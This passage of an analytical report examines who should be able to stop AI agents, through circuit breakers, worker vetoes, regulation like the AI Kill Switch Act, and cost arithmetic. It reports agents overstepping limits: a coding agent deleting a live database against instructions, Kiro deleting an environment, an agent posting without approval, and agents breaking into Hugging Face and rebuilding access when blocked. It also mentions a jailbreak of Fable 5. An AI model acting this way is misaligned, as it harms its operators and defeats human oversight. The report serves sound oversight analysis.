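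A company can avoid most of this delay by restricting the agent sharply at first and restoring its access in steps. A false alarm would make customers wait a little longer, but staff could investigate without losses growing. This approach also suits a suspected attack better. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers when people lose control of an AI by accident and graduated escalation when the AI is acting against them. But that advice concerns incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly. Cutting off an agent inside one company costs little by comparison, and restricting it in small steps would mainly give an attacker more time.

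Graduated steps, like a shutdown, come too late when a single action does the damage. Cerbos itself cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

### A stop open to any worker

Gartner reportedly presented the idea of letting every worker stop an agent as a "one-vote veto" in May 2026. This account comes from an unsigned wiki, whose page *Scaling Agentic AI* summarises a Gartner webinar from an automatic transcript. According to the wiki, Luyan Industries, a Chinese maker of car electronics, let any employee stop a project or an agent's workflow, and its business results improved greatly. The wiki also notes that nobody has independently corroborated this. The transcript may have the company's name wrong, since the wiki calls a presenter Brandon Gummer, while Gartner's *Scaling Agentic AI* (2026) lists Brandon Germer.

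Gartner's own description of the webinar gives a recording date of 9 April and does not mention a veto. According to the wiki, the Luyan case comes from a keynote at Gartner's forum for CIOs. Gartner ThinkCast (2026), the firm's podcast, describes the forum's opening keynote as advice on when to persist with AI projects and when to quit. If that was the keynote, the veto may have been more about cancelling projects than about halting agents at work, but the case is weak evidence either way.

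The idea is more developed than the evidence for it. A second page of the wiki, *Distributed Kill Switch*, says that a worker's stop should take effect immediately, without a support ticket, and that the worker can explain it afterwards. More people should be able to order smaller stops. Anyone might block a single email or end one task, fewer people could pause an agent's work across the whole company, and only a council of executives could end the company's use of agents.

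A veto would have helped the customer-service supervisor who spotted the refund agent's first error on a Saturday afternoon. She needed no technical knowledge to see that the refunds were wrong, but she needed ten minutes to reach an administrator, who took two more to cut off the agent's access. At $3,000 a minute, the shop could have lost $36,000 by then. If she could have stopped the refunds herself within a minute, the shop would have lost at most $3,000.

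Giving more people a stop button also leads to more mistaken stops. If 200 workers each stop an agent wrongly once every two years, the company has about two false stops a week. These hardly matter if each one only holds a single refund until a colleague looks at it. If each one halts the agent for three hours, the company loses 300 hours of the agent's work a year. This is a good reason to let a stop halt less of the agent's work when more people can order it.

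Workers may also fail to stop an agent when they should, like the people in Somerville who walked past the escalator's stop button. An office worker may hesitate because she assumes that the software is more likely to be right than she is, or because she worries that her manager will blame her for the backlog. The first tendency is called automation bias, and Gartner warns about it in agents that only give advice. The wiki recommends training workers, logging every stop and reviewing it without punishing anyone by default. It warns that without training, workers will either stop agents too often or not realise that they can. A company whose 200 workers have not stopped an agent once in a year should check whether the agents really never needed stopping.

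Nor does a worker's stop recall decisions that the agent has already passed to other agents, which the wiki calls an open problem.

### Who sets the limits and who approves the restart

All three proposals reduce the number of decisions that people have to make during an incident, but they leave others:

| Decision | Automatic rule | Graduated restriction | Stop open to any worker |
|---|---|---|---|
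| Before an incident | Which limits trigger a stop, and what it covers | Which permissions to remove first, and how long each step may last | Who may stop what |
| During an incident | Whether to widen the stop | Which step fits the fault | Whether something looks wrong enough to act |
| Before a restart | Whether the fault lay in the agent or in the limit | When to restore each permission | Whether the worker's concern was justified |

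The business owner should propose the thresholds because she knows what a busy day looks like, but she should not approve them alone. If she wants her agent to keep running, she could set them so high that the agent never reaches them. AAGATE makes an executive accountable for the thresholds, which makes sense here because setting a limit on payments also means deciding how much the company is willing to lose. The CISO can check that the limits work and that the agent cannot change them.

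A person should approve the restart, even after an automatic stop. If the agent restarts itself once its refund count falls below the limit, it will repeat the same errors until it reaches the limit again. A supervisor can release a single refund that a worker held by mistake. After a wider stop, the business owner should approve the restart, with the CISO's agreement if anyone suspects an attack. The worker who stopped the agent does not need a veto over its return, but somebody should tell her what the review found, because she may not bother to stop it next time if she never hears back.

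## Shutdowns ordered by governments and model providers

A model provider or a government can shut down a company's agents even if the company has clear rules on who may stop them. An agent that runs on a provider's model stops working if the provider withdraws the model, and a government can order the provider to do that. Such a shutdown can restrain a company that is slow to act, but it usually applies to the whole model, so it also stops agents that were working properly.

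### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on the night of 11 June after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and another model.

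The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export-control directive, which restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

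Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the directive was necessary. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Customers could not judge the dispute, since the directive did not give even Anthropic the details of the security concern.

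Customers had about an hour's notice, and only if they were following the news on a Friday evening. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted Anthropic's announcement in a blog post and noted that Fable still worked at 9:01 p.m. A script that called the model about once a minute got its last answer at 9:57 and an error at 9:59. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces a notice from Anthropic's status page timed at 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. That time is probably in Coordinated Universal Time, which would be 8:50 p.m. on Friday in New York and 2:50 a.m. on Saturday in Paris.

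Some customers bought the models through another company. Amazon told its cloud users that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 18 full days offline. For customers who used Fable through a cloud provider, Anthropic promised only to restore access as quickly as possible.

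### What the withdrawal meant for agents

An agent built on Fable would have received an error message instead of its next step. The message Willison received recommended Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model that remained available. Unless a company had set up an automatic switch to another model, someone had to change the agent's settings. Someone would also have had to deal with the agent's tokens and queued jobs, as they must whenever an agent loses only its model.

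The harm to businesses was probably limited, because Fable had been public for only three days and few companies could have moved important work to it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, still calls the episode a warning for companies that rely on AI. The episode is good evidence of how fast a model can become unavailable, but it provides little evidence of how much harm a company would suffer from losing a model it had used for a year.

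Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) warned customers of the software company Vercel about this and advised them to set up fallback models. A coding agent that had worked well with Fable on 11 June could therefore have some of its steps handled by Opus 4.8 in July. A cautious company would test the agent again before restarting it.

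Providers can also make such changes without an order. Anthropic now plans to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are. A customer's agent might then lose an ability overnight even though nothing was wrong with it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Perez points out that the June order did not rest on any law designed for stopping AI, and that Congress has not passed one. Anthropic objected to how the government acted but agrees that it should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process.

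On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). U.S. Congress records list it as H.R. 9917. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors say that developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The draft that Lieu posted, dated 13 July, has these main terms:

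| Part of the bill | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Covered systems | AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices |
| Covered companies | Those that operate such a system or build it into their own, offer it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Permanent duties | Keep the ability to stop the model, cut off all users or selected accounts, and shut the system down; report a covered incident within 15 days |
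| Covered incidents | Interference with a lawful shutdown; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage; a system hiding its actions, intentions or abilities from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; loss of control |
| Emergency orders | Action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |
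| Appeal | A petition within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order; a decision within five days, with silence counting as refusal; review by a federal appeals court if the company asks within 60 days |

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the orders after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu describes the response as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when milder measures are not enough, but the draft does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure first. It requires an order to be proportionate and directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

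Lieu also says that the government could act against a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Only one of the four kinds of incident requires deaths or damage, so the Secretary could issue an order before anyone was hurt if, for example, a system had hidden an action from its monitors.

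The bill would not have authorised the June order, because a jailbreak found by researchers is not a covered incident. It also would not have prevented the order, because it amends the Homeland Security Act and does not change export-control law. Lieu complains that the government has "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". His bill would add some options in between, but a future administration could still use export controls.

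Most companies that use agents would be affected by the law only as customers. The imaginary shop with the refund agent does not earn $500 million from AI, although a large software company that sells agents built on someone else's model might. After an order, the provider would have to tell its users how the order might affect them, "to the extent practicable", but the draft sets no minimum notice. Only the provider could appeal, and the first decision could take a week. A customer whose payroll agent had gone offline would have no say in the appeal.

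Supporters of the bill argue that the government needs a procedure before the next emergency. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the bill a commonsense safeguard (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). The June case helps the supporters' argument, because the government got a model withdrawn without publishing a threshold or an explanation. Under the bill, the government would have to report its reasons to Congress and defend them in court if the provider asked. Providers would also have to be able to suspend a single account, so the government could stop one dangerous agent and leave everyone else's running.

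TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises concerns about business continuity. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), a marketing article from a research firm, adds that the bill does not define its standard for catastrophic risk and that its penalties weigh more heavily on smaller vendors. The draft bill addresses much of this by listing the incidents that justify an order and setting a revenue threshold that excludes small companies.

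A better objection is that the definitions are broad and can change. The Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. "Loss of control" includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum harm. One customer's misbehaving agent might qualify, and other customers' access to the same model would then depend on what the Secretary considered proportionate.

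The bill had not become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress meets in January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more US bills from September, one of which would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* reports that a British MP has proposed letting the government order the shutdown of a compromised AI system, or of the data centre running it, if the system is likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale.

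### What the EU AI Act asks of companies

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with who can stop a system inside a company, but its main duties cover only "high-risk" AI. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people who oversee it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A company that builds its own high-risk agent and puts it to use under its own name also counts as a provider.

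Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay.

The Act lets companies decide how to organise this oversight, so the overseer could be a security analyst, a business owner or someone else. But the overseer must have the necessary authority, which should rule out, for example, making her get permission from the manager who profits from the agent before she can stop it.

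These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in June 2026 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as education, employment and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

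Gardhouse and colleagues also stress that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness generally would be high-risk, but the refund agent and a coding agent that can delete a live database probably would not. The classification depends mainly on the risk to people's safety and rights, so Articles 14 and 26 may not apply to an agent that could ruin the company using it. Even for high-risk agents, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems meant to work largely on their own.

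### How little other law says about stopping

Few other rules go even this far. Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments, which covers the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop or what to preserve. American state laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a system. The survey leaves out some relevant countries, including Singapore, which has published a framework for agentic AI.

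Perez argues that rules on stopping AI systems rarely specify who may stop one or when. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, for example, advises organisations to assign responsibility for deactivating a system that does not perform as intended, but leaves them to decide who should have it. Official guidance gives a CISO little help in determining whether the security team or the business owner should make the final decision.

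### Planning for the loss of a provider

Gartner's *First Take*, a note on the Kill Switch Act, recommends a "don't-trust-the-vendor" design, in which a business process keeps running if its AI vendor has to go offline. This design first requires a list of dependencies, which a company can add to its inventory of agents. For each agent, the list should show which model the agent uses, whether the company buys that model directly or through a cloud service, who runs the surrounding software, and how long the business process can be interrupted. If the provider runs the whole agent, the company should keep its own copy of the agent's instructions and logs, because it may lose access to those too.

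The list should include the models that supervise agents. Suppose the refund agent runs on one model and a second model checks its payments. If the second model becomes unavailable, the refund agent can keep issuing refunds unchecked. The shop could prevent this by having the payment system refuse any refund that the second model has not checked.

Experts in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* consider the ability to replace an AI system crucial to keeping a business running. A second model from the same provider would have been enough in June, when Opus 4.8 stayed available, but would not help if the provider went offline. A model from another provider would help in that case, although a single order could also cover several powerful models. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government.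 A weaker model may therefore be the safer substitute. A company could also run a model on its own machines, where no provider can switch it off remotely, but the company would then have to maintain and secure it.

A substitute agent may respond differently to the same instructions, so the company should test it in advance and give it fewer permissions at first. The shop might let its usual agent pay refunds of up to $100 without approval, but limit the substitute to $20.

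If a security analyst tries to stop a faulty agent by cutting off its model, automatic switching may connect the agent to another model and keep it running. The software should therefore switch models only when the provider is unavailable, and never after someone in the company has ordered a stop. A drill can test both cases.

For some processes, the best fallback is to have people do the work. Suppose the shop receives 600 refund claims a day and has four employees who can each handle 12 an hour. In an eight-hour day they can process 384, which leaves 216. If an outage lasted 18 days, as Fable's did, the backlog would reach 3,888 claims even if they worked every day. If a tested substitute could take the simplest 300 claims each day, the same four people could handle the rest. They can do this only if they still know how to process claims and have access to the payment system, so the shop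 should have them process some by hand now and then.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises customers to consider whether they need controls based on AI users' nationality. Such controls would not have preserved a customer's access in June, because Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. But a later order might let providers keep serving customers who can show who uses their agents. NEPIC warns that British export rules could cause similar problems for companies with staff abroad.

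A contract can reduce the cost of an outage, but it can't oblige a provider to defy a government order. A company can ask for prompt notice of any order or planned withdrawal, as far as the law allows, and for access to an earlier model in the meantime. It can also ask for its data in a usable form and for a refund of prepaid fees if the model stays offline. Small customers may have to accept the provider's standard terms, but they usually have more control over what they promise their own customers. If the shop guarantees refunds within two working days and has only its four employees to fall back on, it will start breaking that promise around the fourth day of an outage.

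## The cost of stopping too late and of stopping without cause

Most arguments about shutdown authority rely on hypothetical cases, but four incidents between December 2025 and July 2026 can be used to test them. The relevant questions for each incident are how long the harm lasted, how much of that time people spent deciding whether to shut the agent down, and whether the harm would have ended sooner if someone else had made the decision. Companies rarely publicise false stops, which are shutdowns of agents that were working properly, so the cost of these stops has to be estimated.

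### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command in nine seconds.

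Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. He blames Railway for not offering narrower tokens. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the steps for creating a token made the broadest one the easiest to get. Crane and Railway agree that the token gave full access to the account and that Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately. If a person had deleted the volume through Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

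No change in shutdown authority would have prevented the deletion, because even an analyst who was watching the agent and had full power to stop it would have had only nine seconds to understand the command and react.

Authority mattered more during the recovery. Crane alerted two senior people at Railway, including its chief executive, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and when people arrived on Saturday to collect cars, its customers had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

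Railway restored the data on Sunday. It had kept separate backups off-site, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive said that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. This seems to conflict with Crane's original post, which quotes an earlier reply from the chief executive and so suggests that they were already in contact. If the recovery itself took only 30 minutes, most of the two-day delay was probably spent reaching someone who knew about the off-site backups and could order their use. A company can reduce such delays by finding out beforehand whom to call at each of its hosting companies.

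On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through its programming interface would now also be reversible for 48 hours. An agent can still order a deletion, but people have time to cancel it. Crane's ten minutes would have been fast enough. However, the 48 hours can run out over a weekend, since a deletion at four on a Friday afternoon becomes final at four on Sunday. Staff would quickly notice a missing live database, but they might not miss an old archive until Monday.

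### Amazon's Kiro: 13 hours of disruption and a disputed cause

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one source as saying that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

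Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames a user's error in configuring permissions, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. The disruption affected one service, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false". Engadget reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

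These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the agent could have chosen the action while the faulty permissions allowed it. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but gives no duration, so the figure of 13 hours depends on the newspaper's anonymous sources. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the permissions.

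Whichever explanation is right, stopping the agent sooner would probably have made little difference. Deleting an environment usually takes much less time than rebuilding it, so most of the 13 hours probably went on repairs. Neither side says who noticed the problem or whether anyone tried to stop Kiro. Amazon responded by requiring a second engineer's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which gives someone the authority to refuse in advance, when refusing causes only a short delay.

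### Meta: two hours of exposed data

In March 2026, an agent's advice led to a data exposure at Meta that lasted about two hours. The Information reported that an engineer had asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, and the resulting change gave employees access to company and user data they were not authorised to see.

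Here there was time to intervene, but shutting down the agent would not have helped, because it had already posted its answer and a person had made the harmful change. Only someone who controlled access to the data could end the exposure. A rule letting any worker stop an agent would not have helped either, since the worker who followed the advice presumably thought it was correct.

Meta has not published an account of who noticed the exposure or how much of the two hours staff spent noticing it, deciding what to do and repairing it. Clearer authority would have helped if staff spent most of that time looking for someone with permission to close the access, but it would have saved ten minutes at most if nobody noticed for an hour and 50 minutes. Requiring a person to approve the agent's post might have prevented the incident, but only if that person recognised that the advice was bad.

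### Hugging Face: stopping agents that belonged to somebody else

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, raises a different problem because the victim had no control over the agents. OpenAI's test agents were active from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

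Hugging Face's monitoring uses language models to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to a post from SANS, a security training organisation, each of the agents' early probes looked unimportant on its own and fell below the threshold for escalation, which helps to explain why the intrusion was hard to detect. The agents also moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its alerts were slower that weekend.

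Containing the agents took more than one order. They rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Hugging Face had to fix the original weakness, cancel and replace credentials, and rebuild the compromised machines. SANS estimates that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. The agents had left behind test code that responders could not distinguish from malicious software, so replacing the machines was safer than cleaning them.

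Of the four incidents, this one best supports letting a security team act before it knows the cause, because waiting to identify the agents' owner would have prolonged the intrusion by days. But it does not show that different rules would have slowed the responders, since no published account mentions a dispute over permission.

The responders first used commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked much of the work. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

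When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know the source. Citing Reuters, Forlini reports that OpenAI's staff began to see signs that their own agents were involved on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. That was at least five days after the attack ended, though Perez gives four days. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems when the two companies made contact.

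During the attack, Hugging Face could see harm but could defend only its own systems. OpenAI could have halted the agents at their source but apparently did not know they were involved. Giving a different executive at either company the authority to shut agents down would not have solved this. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have, by revealing that the agents were involved.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that companies authorise shutdowns in advance. Hundreds of CISOs reviewed it, and one of its co-authors wrote SANS's post. The recommendations are sensible for a company's own agents, but in a case like this they would help only after the company had recognised the agents as its own.

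### What 1,213 incidents show about stops

Four incidents are too few to show how often stops fail. The largest study so far, by Perez, uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms from AI. He started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, then excluded 80 that he had used to develop his questions and 187 others in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

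After a security robot in a shopping mall hit a small child and resumed its patrol, the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the withdrawal came after the harm. In the 241 incidents that involved a stop, it usually came from an institution. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cut-offs inside the system made the remaining 32 stops.

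Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, initially coded every incident without seeing each other's answers. Perez had fixed the questions beforehand. He used written rules to resolve disagreements and decided some hard cases himself. For each incident without a stop, the study recorded whether one had been available but unused, or possible in principle but absent. For absent stops, it also recorded whether technical capacity or legal and institutional authority was missing.

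The results for agentic systems differ from the rest:

| Incidents without a stop | All systems | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 972 | 82 |
| Stop available but unused | 340 | 47 |
| Stop absent for lack of legal or institutional authority | 506 | 5 |
| Stop absent for lack of technical capacity | 126 | 30 |

Perez emphasises the last two rows. In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system had no available stop, the missing element was technical. This suggests that giving someone more authority is often not enough, because that person may have no working means to use it. But Perez also counts 120 incidents involving agentic systems and reports a stop in about 32% of them, which leaves 82 without one. Only 35 of those had no available stop, which implies that in the other 47 a stop was available and nobody used it. Clearer authority, better training or an earlier warning might have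 helped in those 47 cases, though the totals do not show which of the three.

The study provides little evidence about companies' software agents. Perez's definition of an agentic system also includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved another kind of system. The remaining six involved software agents, which is too few to support a general rule about refund or coding agents. The study also uses "legal authority" mostly to mean whether a court, regulator or other institution could make someone stop a system, rather than which employee may stop a company's own agent.

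The coding is uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Agreement on feasibility scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was also weaker on how autonomous a system was, and there is no agreement score for the choice between a technical and a legal gap. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed five. He had picked difficult cases, so the error rate for the whole study may be lower, but the check shows that both models can make the same mistake.

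The 80% figure comes from a database of reported harms, and a company that quietly stops an agent in time has little reason to report anything. Many entries also concern deepfakes, false information or biased decisions, which differ greatly from an agent that keeps issuing refunds. The study therefore shows that stops are rare among publicly reported AI harms, but not how often companies fail to stop their own agents.

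### The arithmetic of delay and false stops

In a much busier version of the imaginary shop, with no daily cap on refunds, the agent handles 30 claims a minute. If a fault makes it pay all of them wrongly, at an average of $40 each, the shop loses $1,200 a minute.

Suppose staff need 10 minutes to detect the fault, 20 minutes to decide whether to stop the agent, and 5 minutes to stop it. The fault lasts 35 minutes and costs the shop $42,000. If the person who detects the fault has the authority to stop the agent and decides immediately, the fault lasts only the 15 minutes needed to detect it and stop the agent, and the loss falls by $24,000 to $18,000.

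Now suppose that the agent was working properly and an immediate decision stops it for two hours. Staff have to handle 3,600 claims by hand at an extra $6 each, so the false stop costs $21,600.

If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, stopping at once saves an average of $24,000 × *p* compared with waiting, and costs an average of $21,600 × (1 − *p*) in false stops. The two are equal when *p* is 21,600 ÷ 45,600, or about 47%. Stopping at once is cheaper when *p* is higher than that; otherwise, it is cheaper to wait 20 minutes for a decision.

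This assumes that the 20 minutes always lead to the right decision, which favors waiting. It also leaves out the cost of correcting wrong refunds, any money that customers return, and the annoyance of those who have to wait. The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Saving from stopping at once if the fault is real | Cost of a false stop | Stopping at once is cheaper if the chance of a real fault exceeds |
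|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | $21,600 | 47% |
| The decision takes five minutes | $6,000 | $21,600 | 78% |
| A false stop lasts 20 minutes | $24,000 | $3,600 | 13% |
| The payment system blocks nine in ten wrong refunds | $2,400 | $21,600 | 90% |

A practical compromise may be the one in the third row, where the shop puts the agent on hold immediately and uses the same 20 minutes to decide whether to release it. A security analyst or supervisor could order the hold, and the business owner could make the decision. A real fault would still cost $18,000, but a false alarm would leave only 600 claims to handle by hand.

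Suppose the shop has 100 alarms and only 20 are real. Holding the agent for 20 minutes each time saves $480,000 on the real faults and costs $288,000 on the false ones, a net gain of $192,000. If each false stop lasted two hours, the false ones would cost $1,728,000, far more than the $480,000 saved. The right to stop an agent quickly is therefore worth much more if somebody can also restart it quickly. However, ending a hold too early on a real fault would bring back the loss of $1,200 a minute.

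The table also shows why a company should consider authority together with its other controls. If the payment system blocks most wrong refunds, an immediate decision saves little money. Faster detection can also help, since each minute saved is worth $1,200 when the fault is real. But if the shop speeds up detection by making its alarms more sensitive, it will probably have more false alarms.

A calculation in dollars does not suit every agent. If an agent helps schedule urgent medical appointments, even a short false stop might endanger a patient. If an agent may be leaking medical records, the company might reasonably stop it when the chance of a real leak is well below 13%. In both cases, whoever sets the threshold must decide how much weight to give harm to people outside the company.

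### Harms that faster authority can reduce

The incidents differ most in how much time people had to act before the damage was done:

| Incident | Duration of the harm | Who noticed | Who ended it | What would probably have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Nine seconds to delete the data; about two days to recover it | The founder | Railway, by restoring backups | A delay on deletions and a faster route to Railway's decision-makers |
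| AWS and Kiro | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A second person's approval before the change |
| Meta | About two hours | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Review of the agent's advice, or faster closure of the data access |
| Hugging Face | About two and a half days inside its systems | Its AI-assisted monitoring | Its security team | Earlier detection by either company |

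Authorizing a shutdown faster reduces harm that builds up through repeated actions, such as wrong refunds, runaway spending or the gradual copying of records. It can also shorten an intrusion or a data exposure if someone has noticed it and has the means to end it. At most, it prevents the harm that would have occurred while people were deciding.

Only a limit set beforehand can prevent harm from a single fast action, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A delay like Railway's gives people time to cancel an action before it causes a loss, which makes shutdown authority useful where it otherwise would not be. This works for deletions and some payments, but not for disclosures.

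None of the four incidents shows a security team, business owner or ordinary worker losing time arguing over who could stop an agent. Such arguments may not be rare, since companies have little reason to publish them, but the case for changing who holds the authority still depends more on reasoning, and on precedents such as Knight Capital, than on incidents involving AI agents.

### The records that would settle the question

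Companies could learn how much the choice of decision-maker matters by keeping better records. For each incident, a company would need to log when the harm began, when the first warning appeared, when someone noticed it, when they reached a person with authority, when that person decided, and when the harm ended. It should also record who decided and what the stop covered. In the invented example, deciding takes 20 of the 35 minutes. If deciding usually took two minutes in real incidents, companies would do better to spend on detection and technical controls.

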